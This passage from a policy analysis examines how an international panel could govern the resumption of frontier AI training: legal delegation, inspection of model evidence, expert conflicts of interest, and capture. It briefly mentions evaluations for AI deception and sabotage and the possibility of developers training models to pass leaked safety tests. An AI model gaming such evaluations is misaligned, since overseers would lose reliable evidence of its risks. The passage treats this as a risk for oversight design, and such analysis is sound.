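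Daugirdas replies that the filter works only if Congress acts on the body's decisions. Bradley concedes that political conflict and inertia make it hard for Congress to pass laws. If Congress fails to implement a decision, the United States breaks its promise without anyone having chosen to, and other countries lose the benefit of having created the body.

*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012) argues that courts should review international delegations no more strictly than domestic ones. The countries negotiating the Montreal Protocol couldn't agree in advance on how to phase out methyl bromide, so they left the exemptions to later meetings. A court that blocks such arrangements may prevent the agreement. The conditions for relaxing restrictions on AI are similar, because nobody can write them in full before the research exists. But relaxing those restrictions is a more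 important decision than exempting uses of a pesticide, and the argument for a democratic filter grows stronger with the importance of the decision.

### Europe

European Union law also limits delegation. In Meroni v High Authority (1958), an Italian steel company challenged a levy that two private-law bodies in Brussels had helped to administer. The European Court of Justice held that the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community could delegate clearly defined tasks under its supervision, but not wide discretion that amounted to making economic policy.

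The court loosened this rule in 2014, when it rejected Britain's challenge to the power of the EU's financial markets agency to ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope that the price will fall). Using the power involved difficult judgments, but the agency could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or stability that national regulators had not adequately addressed. It also had to consult other bodies, and each ban expired after at most three months unless the agency renewed it.

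An EU agency would probably satisfy this standard if it checked whether developers had passed specified tests, but probably not if it chose how much danger Europeans should accept. These cases concern bodies inside the EU, but the court reasoned similarly about an international one in a 1977 opinion on a proposed inland shipping fund to be shared with Switzerland. It objected to other parts of the plan but accepted the fund's power to make binding decisions because the draft agreement defined that power precisely.

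Germany's constitution allows the country to transfer powers to international organizations, but a transfer that in substance changes the constitution needs two-thirds majorities in both chambers of parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court enforces this requirement. In February 2020 it voided Germany's approval of a European patent court because only about 35 members of the Bundestag, the lower house, had been present for the vote. The Bundestag later voted again and approved the patent court with the required majority.

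The court also reviews whether European institutions have exceeded the powers that Germany gave them. By 2020 the European Central Bank (ECB) had bought more than €2 trillion of government bonds, and the EU's top court had approved the program. In May of that year the German court called that approval incomprehensible. It found that the ECB had not shown it had weighed the program's benefits against side effects such as losses for savers. The court ruled that Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB supplied an explanation. The ECB provided documents, the Bundestag declared itself satisfied in July, and the purchases continued.

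A resumption panel could probably meet a demand like this by publishing its reasons. Its independence might be harder to defend, because expert control of AI has no track record comparable to that of independent central banks. In 1993 the same German court accepted the future European Central Bank's freedom from democratic control as an exception, partly because research and experience suggested that such banks protect the value of money better.

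### China

China's cabinet, the State Council, negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. The constitution doesn't settle whether a ratified treaty automatically becomes domestic law. Some statutes give treaties priority over conflicting Chinese law, while in other fields, such as world trade, courts apply the domestic laws that implement the treaty. A 2023 law on foreign relations requires China to carry out its treaties in good faith, but without harming its sovereignty, security or public interests.

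In China, the legal obstacles matter less than the political ones. Chinese courts can't strike down national laws, and they work under the leadership of the Communist Party. If the party's leaders accepted a panel's ruling, the Standing Committee could quickly pass any law needed to carry it out, and a developer would have little hope of blocking that law in court. If the leaders rejected the ruling, Chinese courts would probably not enforce it. In 2016 a tribunal under the law of the sea convention, which China had ratified, ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, and the Chinese government declared the ruling null and void.

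This makes it easier for China to give legal effect to a ruling, but harder to assure others that it will keep doing so. American negotiators could point to a statute that their president couldn't simply ignore, while Chinese negotiators would mostly be offering the current leadership's word.

### Three workarounds

A country has three main ways to connect a panel's decisions to its own law.

| Workaround | If national authorities do nothing after the panel decides | Main weakness |
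|---|---|---|
| A statute adopts the panel's decisions in advance | The decision takes effect | Courts may find that the legislature gave away its power |
| A national agency must consider each decision | The existing limit stays | The agency may refuse to follow the panel |
| Each decision returns to the legislature | The existing limit stays | The legislature may never vote |

Congress has passed laws that adopt outside decisions in advance. The Controlled Substances Act requires the attorney general to control a substance, without making the usual findings, if an older drug treaty requires it. *The Controlled Substances Act* (2023) argues that this provision is an unconstitutional delegation. The Lacey Act makes it a crime to trade in wildlife taken in violation of foreign law, and an article from the Federalist Society makes the same objection to it. Federal appeals courts have upheld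 the Lacey Act, and both laws remain in force, but neither gives a foreign body control over a technology as important as AI.

If the panel can only block a restart, Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by setting the limit itself and barring agencies from raising it without the panel's approval. The panel would make no law, because the limit would come from Congress. In Currin v. Wallace (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the government regulate a tobacco market only if two-thirds of the growers voting approved. A future Congress could still repeal the limit, whatever the treaty required.

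Under the second workaround, an agency decides after considering the panel's findings. Daugirdas notes that this avoids both repeatedly passing new laws and directly transferring power abroad, but that it may leave Congress with little influence. The president would gain that influence, especially since the Supreme Court has recently let presidents remove several agency heads despite statutes meant to protect them. A president tempted to restart training early could then press the agency to allow it.

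Sending every decision to the legislature is the most democratic choice and the slowest. It might suit one large increase in the limit, but it would work badly for emergency cuts or a series of small steps. Congress could speed things up by letting a decision stand unless it objected. It did this with military base closures. Once the president approved an independent commission's list, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the list within 45 days. Congress rejected none of the four lists between 1991 and 2005. Under INS v. Chadha (1983), Congress can reject such a decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A president who liked the panel's ruling could therefore protect it with the support of just over a third of either house.

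### A developer goes to court

Suppose the panel rules that the limit must stay at 10^24 operations, and an American developer that wants to train with 10^25 sues.

If the Senate approved the treaty but Congress passed no law to implement it, the developer may not need to sue. It could start training, and after Medellín the government would struggle to identify a law the developer had broken, even though the United States would be violating the treaty.

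If Congress set the limit by statute and let an agency raise it, the developer would be challenging an American rule. A court would mainly ask whether the agency had considered the evidence and explained its refusal to raise the limit. The agency would probably win if it described the panel's tests and said why it found them convincing. If it only cited the panel's ruling, the developer could argue that foreigners had made the decision. The developer's best constitutional case would be against a statute that defined the legal limit as whatever the panel chose.

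When a court rules might matter more than who wins. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the methyl bromide exemptions for 2005 in August 2006, when growers had presumably long since used the gas. A disputed training run might take only a month, so if a judge suspended the limit during the lawsuit, the company could finish training its model before an appeals court heard the arguments. The statute should therefore keep the limit in force during any lawsuit.

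Suppose the panel permits 10^25 operations but American law still forbids anything above 10^24. A developer that relied on the panel's approval would still be breaking American law. The United States probably wouldn't be breaking the treaty, since a treaty that permits training usually doesn't oblige a country to allow it. But if Chinese law followed the panel at once, Chinese developers could start while American ones waited for Congress. Congress could guard against this by tying the American limit to the panel's. In 1998 it told EPA to phase out methyl bromide on a schedule "not more stringent than" the Montreal Protocol's. But that provision referred to the protocol as it stood on a fixed date, so Congress knew what it was adopting. An automatic link to the panel's future decisions would raise the constitutional problem again, this time with the panel loosening American law.

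People who feared the restart might sue as well, but they would have to show that it threatened them personally. The D.C. Circuit let the environmental group sue because experts estimated that EPA's rule gave each person a lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer of between one in 200,000 and one in 129,000. That meant two to four cases among the group's nearly half a million members. Experts for both sides used the same model of ozone loss. Opponents of an AI restart could claim a far larger risk, but they would have no agreed model to prove it.

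## What the body would need to see, and who would let it

If a developer sued over a refusal to raise the limit, a court would ask what evidence the refusal was based on. Companies hold most of that evidence and guard it from competitors, and intelligence agencies hold much of the rest. Even with full legal authority, a panel could therefore be unable to reach a sound decision because the companies and agencies would not show it enough evidence.

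### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What the panel would use it for | What a leak could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (a trained model's parameters), or supervised use of them | Running its own tests and examining the model's inner workings | Anyone with enough chips could run the model and strip out its safeguards |
| Training code and data | Checking the size of a run and what behavior it rewarded | Rivals could copy the methods and get stronger models from the same compute |
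| Safety test results | Checking developers' claims and following trends from one model to the next | Attackers could learn which safeguards fail, and developers could train models to pass |
| Incident records | Learning how models and safeguards behave outside tests | Attackers could repeat an incident, and companies might report fewer of them |
| Intelligence on secret projects | Judging whether every state is observing the halt | The accused government could find and silence the source |

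Testing finished models wouldn't be enough. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, so the body would need to see records from the whole of training and talk to the staff who ran it.

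Evaluators' confidence can depend on a model's incident record. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident without the model's weeks of public use, which had passed with no major incident. A panel deciding whether to allow a new model to be trained would have no such record for that model.

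The weights are the most valuable item, but their size makes them fairly easy to guard. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. If a secure facility let out only one megabyte of test results a day, smuggling the model out that way would take almost 550 years. A training method is harder to guard because it might fit on one page, which an inspector could memorize.

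Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March and probed its systems in May in a failed attempt to reach internal data. A panel that held secrets from every leading developer would attract national intelligence services, which is a good reason for it to examine weights and code where they are stored and keep no copies.

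### How inspectors protect secrets now

Chemical companies had similar fears about the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its drafters added an annex on confidentiality. Staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the head of the OPCW can waive the legal immunity of anyone who seriously breaches them.

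During a surprise inspection, the host country can also use "managed access", which allows it to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid has no banned purpose. The US Senate went further when it approved the convention in 1997, insisting that no sample leave American territory for analysis.

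Managed access suits chemical plants because inspectors can usually check for weapons, such as nerve agent, without learning trade secrets, such as the recipe for a drug. Inspectors at an AI company may need to see the trade secrets themselves, because how a model was trained helps determine whether it is dangerous.

The IAEA lets a state keep especially sensitive nuclear plant designs on its own premises, as long as inspectors can return to examine them. States may also reject individual inspectors, and Iran used this right in 2023 to bar several of the agency's most experienced ones. A similar rule for AI could let a government remove the inspectors who best understood its models.

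The International Atomic Energy Agency has no spies of its own, but it accepts intelligence from member states. In February 1993 the United States allowed it to show satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea to its board. The board then demanded access, and North Korea refused.

### The UN inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began searching Iraq for banned weapons in 1991. Governments lent it most of its inspectors, and the United States flew spy planes for it. Governments also gave it information about Iraq's imports of a growth medium for bacteria, which helped inspectors press Iraq into admitting in 1995 that it had run a biological weapons program.

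From 1996 the inspectors also listened to the radio traffic of Iraqi security units that they suspected of hiding weapons. Some of those units protected President Saddam Hussein, so the same recordings could help a foreign government that wanted to remove him. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US technicians had hidden listening equipment in the commission's remote monitoring system and collected Iraqi military communications for Washington without telling the commission's leaders. The US government denied that it had gathered information through UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi regime.

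By then the inspectors had left. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, and Iraq then kept weapons inspectors out for almost four years. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies as an excuse for obstructing them, and the reports showed that the accusation was partly true.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted on giving none back. A resumption panel should copy both rules, although they would not stop an inspector from secretly working for a government. The temptation would be greater than in Iraq, because an inspector at a leading AI company could learn how to build the technology the halt restricts.

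### What the draft treaty would require

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Under their draft treaty, inspectors would examine training code and data only under supervision, with a log of their access, and could not take storage devices away. A developer could refuse to show them something, but the refusal would be grounds for denying the training run.

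Under this rule, a developer that wants to train loses by withholding evidence. But the rule works only when somebody has applied for permission. If the panel were deciding whether to raise the limit for everyone, a developer that was content with the halt could withhold its evidence and lose nothing. The treaty would need a separate duty to disclose, at least for safety tests and incidents.

The draft's rules on hardware are more intrusive. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. The coalition would look for hidden chips using intelligence, power-consumption data, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. American and Chinese inspectors would review the code for each other's training runs, so the country with the better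 methods would have more to lose from these reviews.

### What developers let outsiders see in 2026

Companies have begun to voluntarily give outside evaluators access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

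These terms are better than the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it did not remove anything.

In a November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR's evaluators saw more than they could show readers. Most of them concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

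The access was still worth having. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's public report in August said AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, while the private version said it plausibly had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

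OpenAI's program is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A short delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but a company could also use one to withhold findings until after an awkward decision.

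Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about access. For six weeks, Transluce staff approved by OpenAI can test a handful of models and read their step-by-step reasoning. They will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it. OpenAI decides whether they get any further access. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

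Apollo's six evaluators have four months to assess OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule that they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can verify it independently. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers have since warned that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

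Both companies chose their evaluators and still kept control over much of the evidence. They would be far more guarded with an international panel that included citizens of a rival power, and their governments would probably insist on that caution. So a treaty would have to give the panel a right of access and let someone other than the company settle disputes about redactions. METR, Apollo and Transluce may currently say publicly when restrictions affected their conclusions, and that right is worth keeping.

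There is also some evidence that one body can examine several competitors. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Checking claims without seeing everything

In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA scientists worked on a way to confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. An instrument measured the contents behind an "information barrier" and showed only a green or red light. The project ended in 2002, and neither country put the device into regular use. Each side had to be sure that the other had not tampered with it.

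An AI panel could do something similar by running agreed tests on a sealed computer that released only the results. The panel would have to know that it was testing the right model. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, helps because changing even one of the model's parameters changes the code. But a hash only shows that the model is the one the developer registered, which might be less dangerous than the one it uses.

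Inspectors could also check how a developer trained a model. The developer would save copies at regular intervals, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen segments on its premises to see whether they led from one copy to the next. If a run had 1,000 segments and the developer had falsified 30, checking 100 at random would catch at least one with a probability of about

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96.

This is still a research method, partly because different chips give slightly different results. It also can't reveal a run that the developer never declared.

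Confidential computing is further along. Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of what they ran, and Nvidia has sold AI chips with this feature since 2023. But in 2025 researchers extracted secret keys from leading systems of this type by attaching inexpensive equipment to a server's memory. A government that controls a data center would have plenty of time to try the same attack. China would also have to trust signatures that depend on an American company.

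Zero-knowledge proofs would require less trust, because they let a developer prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result while keeping the weights secret. For now they suit small, specific claims, because producing a proof takes far longer than the computation itself. By 2024 researchers could prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes, but running that pass normally takes a tiny fraction of that time. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the computation, proving a 29-day training run on the same chips would take 79 years.

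### When the evidence has to stay secret

Suppose the United States tells the panel that China is training a powerful model in a hidden facility, but won't explain how it knows. Other states had put the chance of such a project at 5%. They think the United States would make the accusation 90% of the time if it were true, and 20% of the time if it were false, through error or because it wanted an excuse to resume. They should now put the chance at

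(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 19%.

If they thought the United States would make a false accusation only 2% of the time, the answer would be about 70%. Past mistakes therefore matter a great deal. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying partly on an informant who had invented them.

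The IAEA faced this problem with Iran. Member states gave the agency documents that suggested Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon in the past, but in 2008 the agency reported that it was not authorized to give Iran copies of much of the material. Iran called the documents forgeries. The agency compared them with information from other states and with its own findings, and in 2011 judged them credible overall.

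The safest use of secret intelligence is to tell inspectors where to look. If they find a hidden data center, the panel can rely on what they saw and leave the source out of its verdict. But some intelligence, such as an intercepted conversation about a new training method, may give inspectors nothing to look for. The panel could let a few members whom both great powers trust examine such evidence and say whether it supports the accusation, though everyone else would have to take their word for it.

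Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, opposes that kind of reliance. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for outsiders simply to audit companies' claims, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. Her argument applies strongly to a resumption panel, because scientists outside the panel can't find mistakes in evidence they haven't seen.

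A treaty could require more open evidence for resuming training than for extending a halt. Secret evidence might be enough to extend a halt for 90 days while inspectors investigated, but not to extend it again without confirmation. A finding that training was safe to resume would have to rest on evidence that every member state could examine or check by technical means, since a mistake might be permanent. But the best evidence of safety may be a detailed account of how a developer trained its models, so the leading country might have to choose between giving its methods to its rivals and leaving the halt in place.

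## Who could serve on the body when most frontier experts work for developers

The body would need members who can interpret the records of a training run. Most people with that skill work for the companies that would gain or lose from the body's decision, and some would give up a great deal of money by leaving.

### Where the experts work

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States by matching their publications to employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Researchers who left universities permanently published 65% fewer papers per year after leaving, so outsiders learned less about their work.

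People who build the leading models are even more concentrated in companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies working alone produced 87 and universities working alone produced one. According to Fortune (2026), relatively few researchers and engineers have the experience to train and improve frontier models.

However, according to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the additional graduates took jobs in academia. They could help staff a panel, but few universities have the computers to give them experience with frontier training.

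Pay helps explain the move to industry. Among researchers who publish, the top 1% in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in academia (both in 2015 dollars). In 2025, OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million per employee, according to Fortune (2026). The same year, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, advertised a job (*Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*) paying between £65,000 and £145,000. More than half of the top figure was a special allowance for technical talent.

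Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 widened the gap again. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) put the average employee's wealth at over $40 million. Early employees pull that average up, but *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million each. If a panel member kept $10 million in a developer's shares and a decision to resume training raised their price by 10%, the member would gain $1 million, about five years' pay at the top of the British scale. But someone who has already sold $10 million in shares can easily afford to work for a public salary.

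### Ties that could sway a member

Current employment is the easiest tie to see. Four of the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI hold their main jobs at large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Their employers can promote or dismiss them, but this tie ends if they resign.

People can still own shares in a developer after they stop working there. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic over safety in September, left two months before any of his stock there would have vested. He said he had nothing left to gain from Anthropic's valuation, but he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

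Research funding and free computing time can tie academics to companies that have never employed them. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry links behind half of the papers it examined, although only 21% of authors had ties themselves. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the industry investment it measured. If AI research follows the same pattern, a committee that picks the best-known professors will also pick many of the best funded. Nonprofits have funders too. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of the company back several organizations that warn about AI. That backing doesn't show that money changed what the organizations wrote, but a rival company or government would bring it up.

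A member whose term ends in three years will need another job, and developers offer the best-paid ones. A disclosure form won't show whether the member hopes to work for one.

The last tie is a prior public commitment for or against a halt, which may not involve money. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), and more than a thousand people signed the July statement on pacing. TERA's *Conflict of Interest and Bias Policy for VCCEP*, written for reviews of chemicals, classes a financial stake in the product as a conflict of interest but a previous public position as a bias. This distinction is sensible because people who study a danger for years usually form an opinion about it.

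Disqualifying experts for their opinions can backfire. In 2007 EPA removed Deborah Rice, a toxicologist with no ties to industry, as chair of a panel on flame retardants. A chemical industry lobby had accused her of bias, according to PBS's *Ouster of Scientist from EPA Panel Shows Industry Clout* (2013). As an official in Maine, she had spoken in favor of banning one of the chemicals. EWG, an environmental advocacy group, pointed out that EPA let scientists employed by chemical manufacturers sit on panels that reviewed their employers' products. A resumption panel would do better to include people with opposing views than to look for experts who have none.

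### Can people with money at stake judge honestly?

Medicine has the most evidence on experts with industry ties. Defenders of these experts say that companies hire the people who know most, and that scientists value their reputations more than consulting fees. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. At least one participant disclosed a financial tie at 73% of the meetings, but excluding everyone with a tie would not have reversed the majority in any of the votes they examined.

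Critics reply that money can influence people who sincerely believe they are being fair. A 2017 Cochrane review of earlier research found that studies sponsored by a drug or device manufacturer reached favorable conclusions about 34% more often than other studies did. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) looked at individual votes on the same drug committees from 1997 to 2011. Members without ties voted for a company's product about 52% of the time, compared with about 63% for members with a tie only to that company and about 84% for those who sat on its advisory boards.

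Eleven percentage points can matter a lot in a close decision. Suppose a ten-member panel needs seven votes to resume training, and each member votes independently. If each has a 52% chance of voting yes, the panel will resume about 21% of the time. At 63%, it will resume about 46% of the time. Lurie's committees may have avoided this effect because most of their votes weren't close.

Pham-Kanter found no such tendency among members with ties to several competing companies, perhaps because those ties offset one another. Ties to several AI developers would offset one another less. Approving one company's drug can hurt its rivals, but ending a halt could raise the value of every developer at once. The exception is a company in the lead, which might prefer a halt that stops the others from catching up.

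Disclosing a conflict of interest is a weak remedy on its own. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who were paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more for high guesses suggested about $20 when this was not disclosed and about $24 when it was. The people they advised allowed for the bias, but not enough. Experts with a public reputation might behave better than strangers in a laboratory, but a panel can't assume that declaring an interest will make its members more careful.

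### Two international precedents

The Montreal Protocol's technology panel relies on disclosure and has worked well. It needs industry experts because they know which substitutes perform in practice. One co-chair of its fire suppression committee is a retired aerospace engineer with more than 36 years' experience replacing halons, fire-fighting gases that destroy ozone. UNEP's *Fire Suppression TOC Members* lists him under Collins Aerospace. Under the guidelines that governments adopted in UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*, members declare their interests every year, and the declarations are public.

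Having industry experts on the Montreal Protocol's technical panel is safer than it would be on an AI panel, for two reasons. Companies that sold substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals wanted stricter limits, while users of those chemicals wanted looser ones, so industry experts had reasons to check one another's claims. UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* also bar the panel from recommending policy, so governments can discount advice that looks self-interested. No one could do that if a resumption panel made binding decisions.

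During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the World Health Organization kept the names of its Emergency Committee's members secret, saying that this would protect them from outside pressure. The committee's advice had commercial consequences, because some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. In June 2010, an investigation by the medical journal *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that makers of flu drugs had paid experts who helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe also criticized the secrecy and said that governments had wasted large sums. When WHO published the names that August, it emerged that several members had declared links to drug companies, such as consulting work or laboratory funding.

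In 2011, an independent review led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence of wrongdoing. But it criticized WHO for keeping the names secret for so long, and recommended publishing them and managing conflicts of interest more clearly. Because of the secrecy, WHO could not answer its critics while the decisions still mattered. A resumption panel should publish its members' names and interests before it hears any evidence, and give them secure terms of office to protect them from pressure.

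### Hiring from the developers

National AI institutes show that a public body can attract people from developers despite paying less. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. It says its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has been less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead it, then replaced him before he had finished the hiring process. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models, but *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes no official giving that as the reason. *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (Axios, 2026) reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned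 three months later. Higher salaries would not have prevented either departure if politics was the cause.

### What each remedy would cost

Selling shares in a developer removes an expert's most measurable tie to it. This has become easier for Anthropic's staff now that the company is publicly traded. US law lets federal officials postpone capital gains tax when they sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest, and governments could offer panel members the same relief. The panel would still lose candidates who have a lot of unvested stock, which they would forfeit by leaving their employer. A strict rule would also have to cover ordinary index funds, since AI and chip companies make up a large part of them.

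A cooling-off period is a required wait between working for a developer and serving on the panel, in either order. A wait before serving reduces the panel's expertise, because a researcher who left a company two years ago may not know its current methods. That knowledge would go out of date more slowly during a halt, though, because nobody would be training frontier models. A wait after serving reduces the temptation to please a future employer, but it requires members to give up their best-paid years. Paying ten departing members the equivalent of OpenAI's average 2025 stock award each year for two years would cost about $30 million, which is very little for governments given the stakes.

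Recusal means a member sits out a decision that affects a personal interest. Experts who advise under the UN biodiversity treaty pledge to do this if a conflict is established, and the chairs of the EU chemicals agency's committees can impose restrictions on members, according to ECHA's *Prevention and Management of potential Conflicts of Interest* (2024). Recusal works well when the panel is judging one company's safety case, but it fails when the panel is deciding whether to raise the limit for all developers, because every member with a stake in any developer would have to sit out.

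With paid secondment, a developer lends an engineer to the panel for a year or two, and the panel pays the salary. Seconded engineers would have the most current knowledge but the least independence, since they expect to return to the company and the company can choose whom to lend. UN weapons inspectors on loan from governments raised similar doubts about independence in Iraq. Seconded staff could explain how training systems work, but they shouldn't vote or examine their own employer.

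Governments could instead train a corps of evaluators who expect to spend their careers in public service. This would produce the most independent staff, but it would take years. A halt would also deprive the evaluators of frontier models to practice on, though they could train smaller models and take part in any supervised runs the treaty allowed. The corps would also need protection from politics. In 2025 Lawfare discussed a reported plan to dismiss all probationary employees at the US standards agency that houses the American AI center.

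Some members could come from adjacent fields such as nuclear safety, aviation, cybersecurity and statistics. They know how safety arguments fail, and few own stock options in an AI company. But they would struggle to tell whether a developer had tested a model hard enough to reveal its full abilities, or whether a result from a small model would hold for one ten times larger. They could make up a majority of the voting members if AI specialists worked for them and could publish their disagreements.

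Researchers who have recently left the companies are the obvious specialists to recruit. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that Joe Benton and Josh Engels moved into independent safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems. But people who resign over safety are probably more worried than those who stay, so a staff recruited only from them would lean toward keeping the halt.

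AI systems could do some of the specialists' work, such as searching training code for undeclared changes. But the best systems come from the developers under review, so relying on them creates another tie between the panel and those developers. A model might also miss flaws it shares with the model it is checking. The panel could give the same task to models from several companies and have people investigate any differences in the answers, although models trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes.

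### Whose nationals?

American institutions contributed to 50 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and Chinese institutions to 30, so most candidates with frontier experience work in one of two rival countries. Applying the UN panel's limit of two members per nationality would keep either country from dominating a resumption panel, but would also exclude most of the people who have trained frontier models.

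Each government would have reasons to distrust the other's nominees. The United States could point to a 2017 Chinese law that requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. China could reply that American developers work with American intelligence too, and could point to a report, cited by Mitchell, that the National Security Agency was using an Anthropic model. Citizenship is also a poor guide to loyalty. Akcigit and colleagues found that a growing share of researchers in American industry come from China. Both governments might distrust a Chinese citizen who had spent ten years at a California company.

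National institutes use security clearances to screen staff. The British institute requires one, and candidates normally need at least two years' residence in the country, according to the job advertisement *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. But an international panel can't let one government's security service decide who is trustworthy.

Members from third countries would help. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person, according to Stanford HAI, though some experts outside the United States work for American companies. The American and Chinese governments could also each reject a limited number of candidates without giving a reason. If each could strike five names from a list of 30, at least 20 would remain for ten seats. For the technical work, an American and a Chinese specialist could examine the same evidence separately and report to the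 whole panel, so that neither government had to rely on the other's expert.

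## How an expert body is captured, politicized or loses its legitimacy

A panel that starts with well-chosen members can still go wrong once it controls something that companies and governments badly want. It is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to regulate, as when developers persuade it to accept weak tests. Governments politicize a panel when they change its findings or membership for political ends. People who want frontier training banned forever could also steer a panel, for example by getting it to demand proof that no developer could supply. Legitimacy is people's belief that the panel has the right to decide, even when they dislike the result. A panel can lose legitimacy without anyone steering it, and an honest mistake at a bad moment may be enough.

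### What would prove capture

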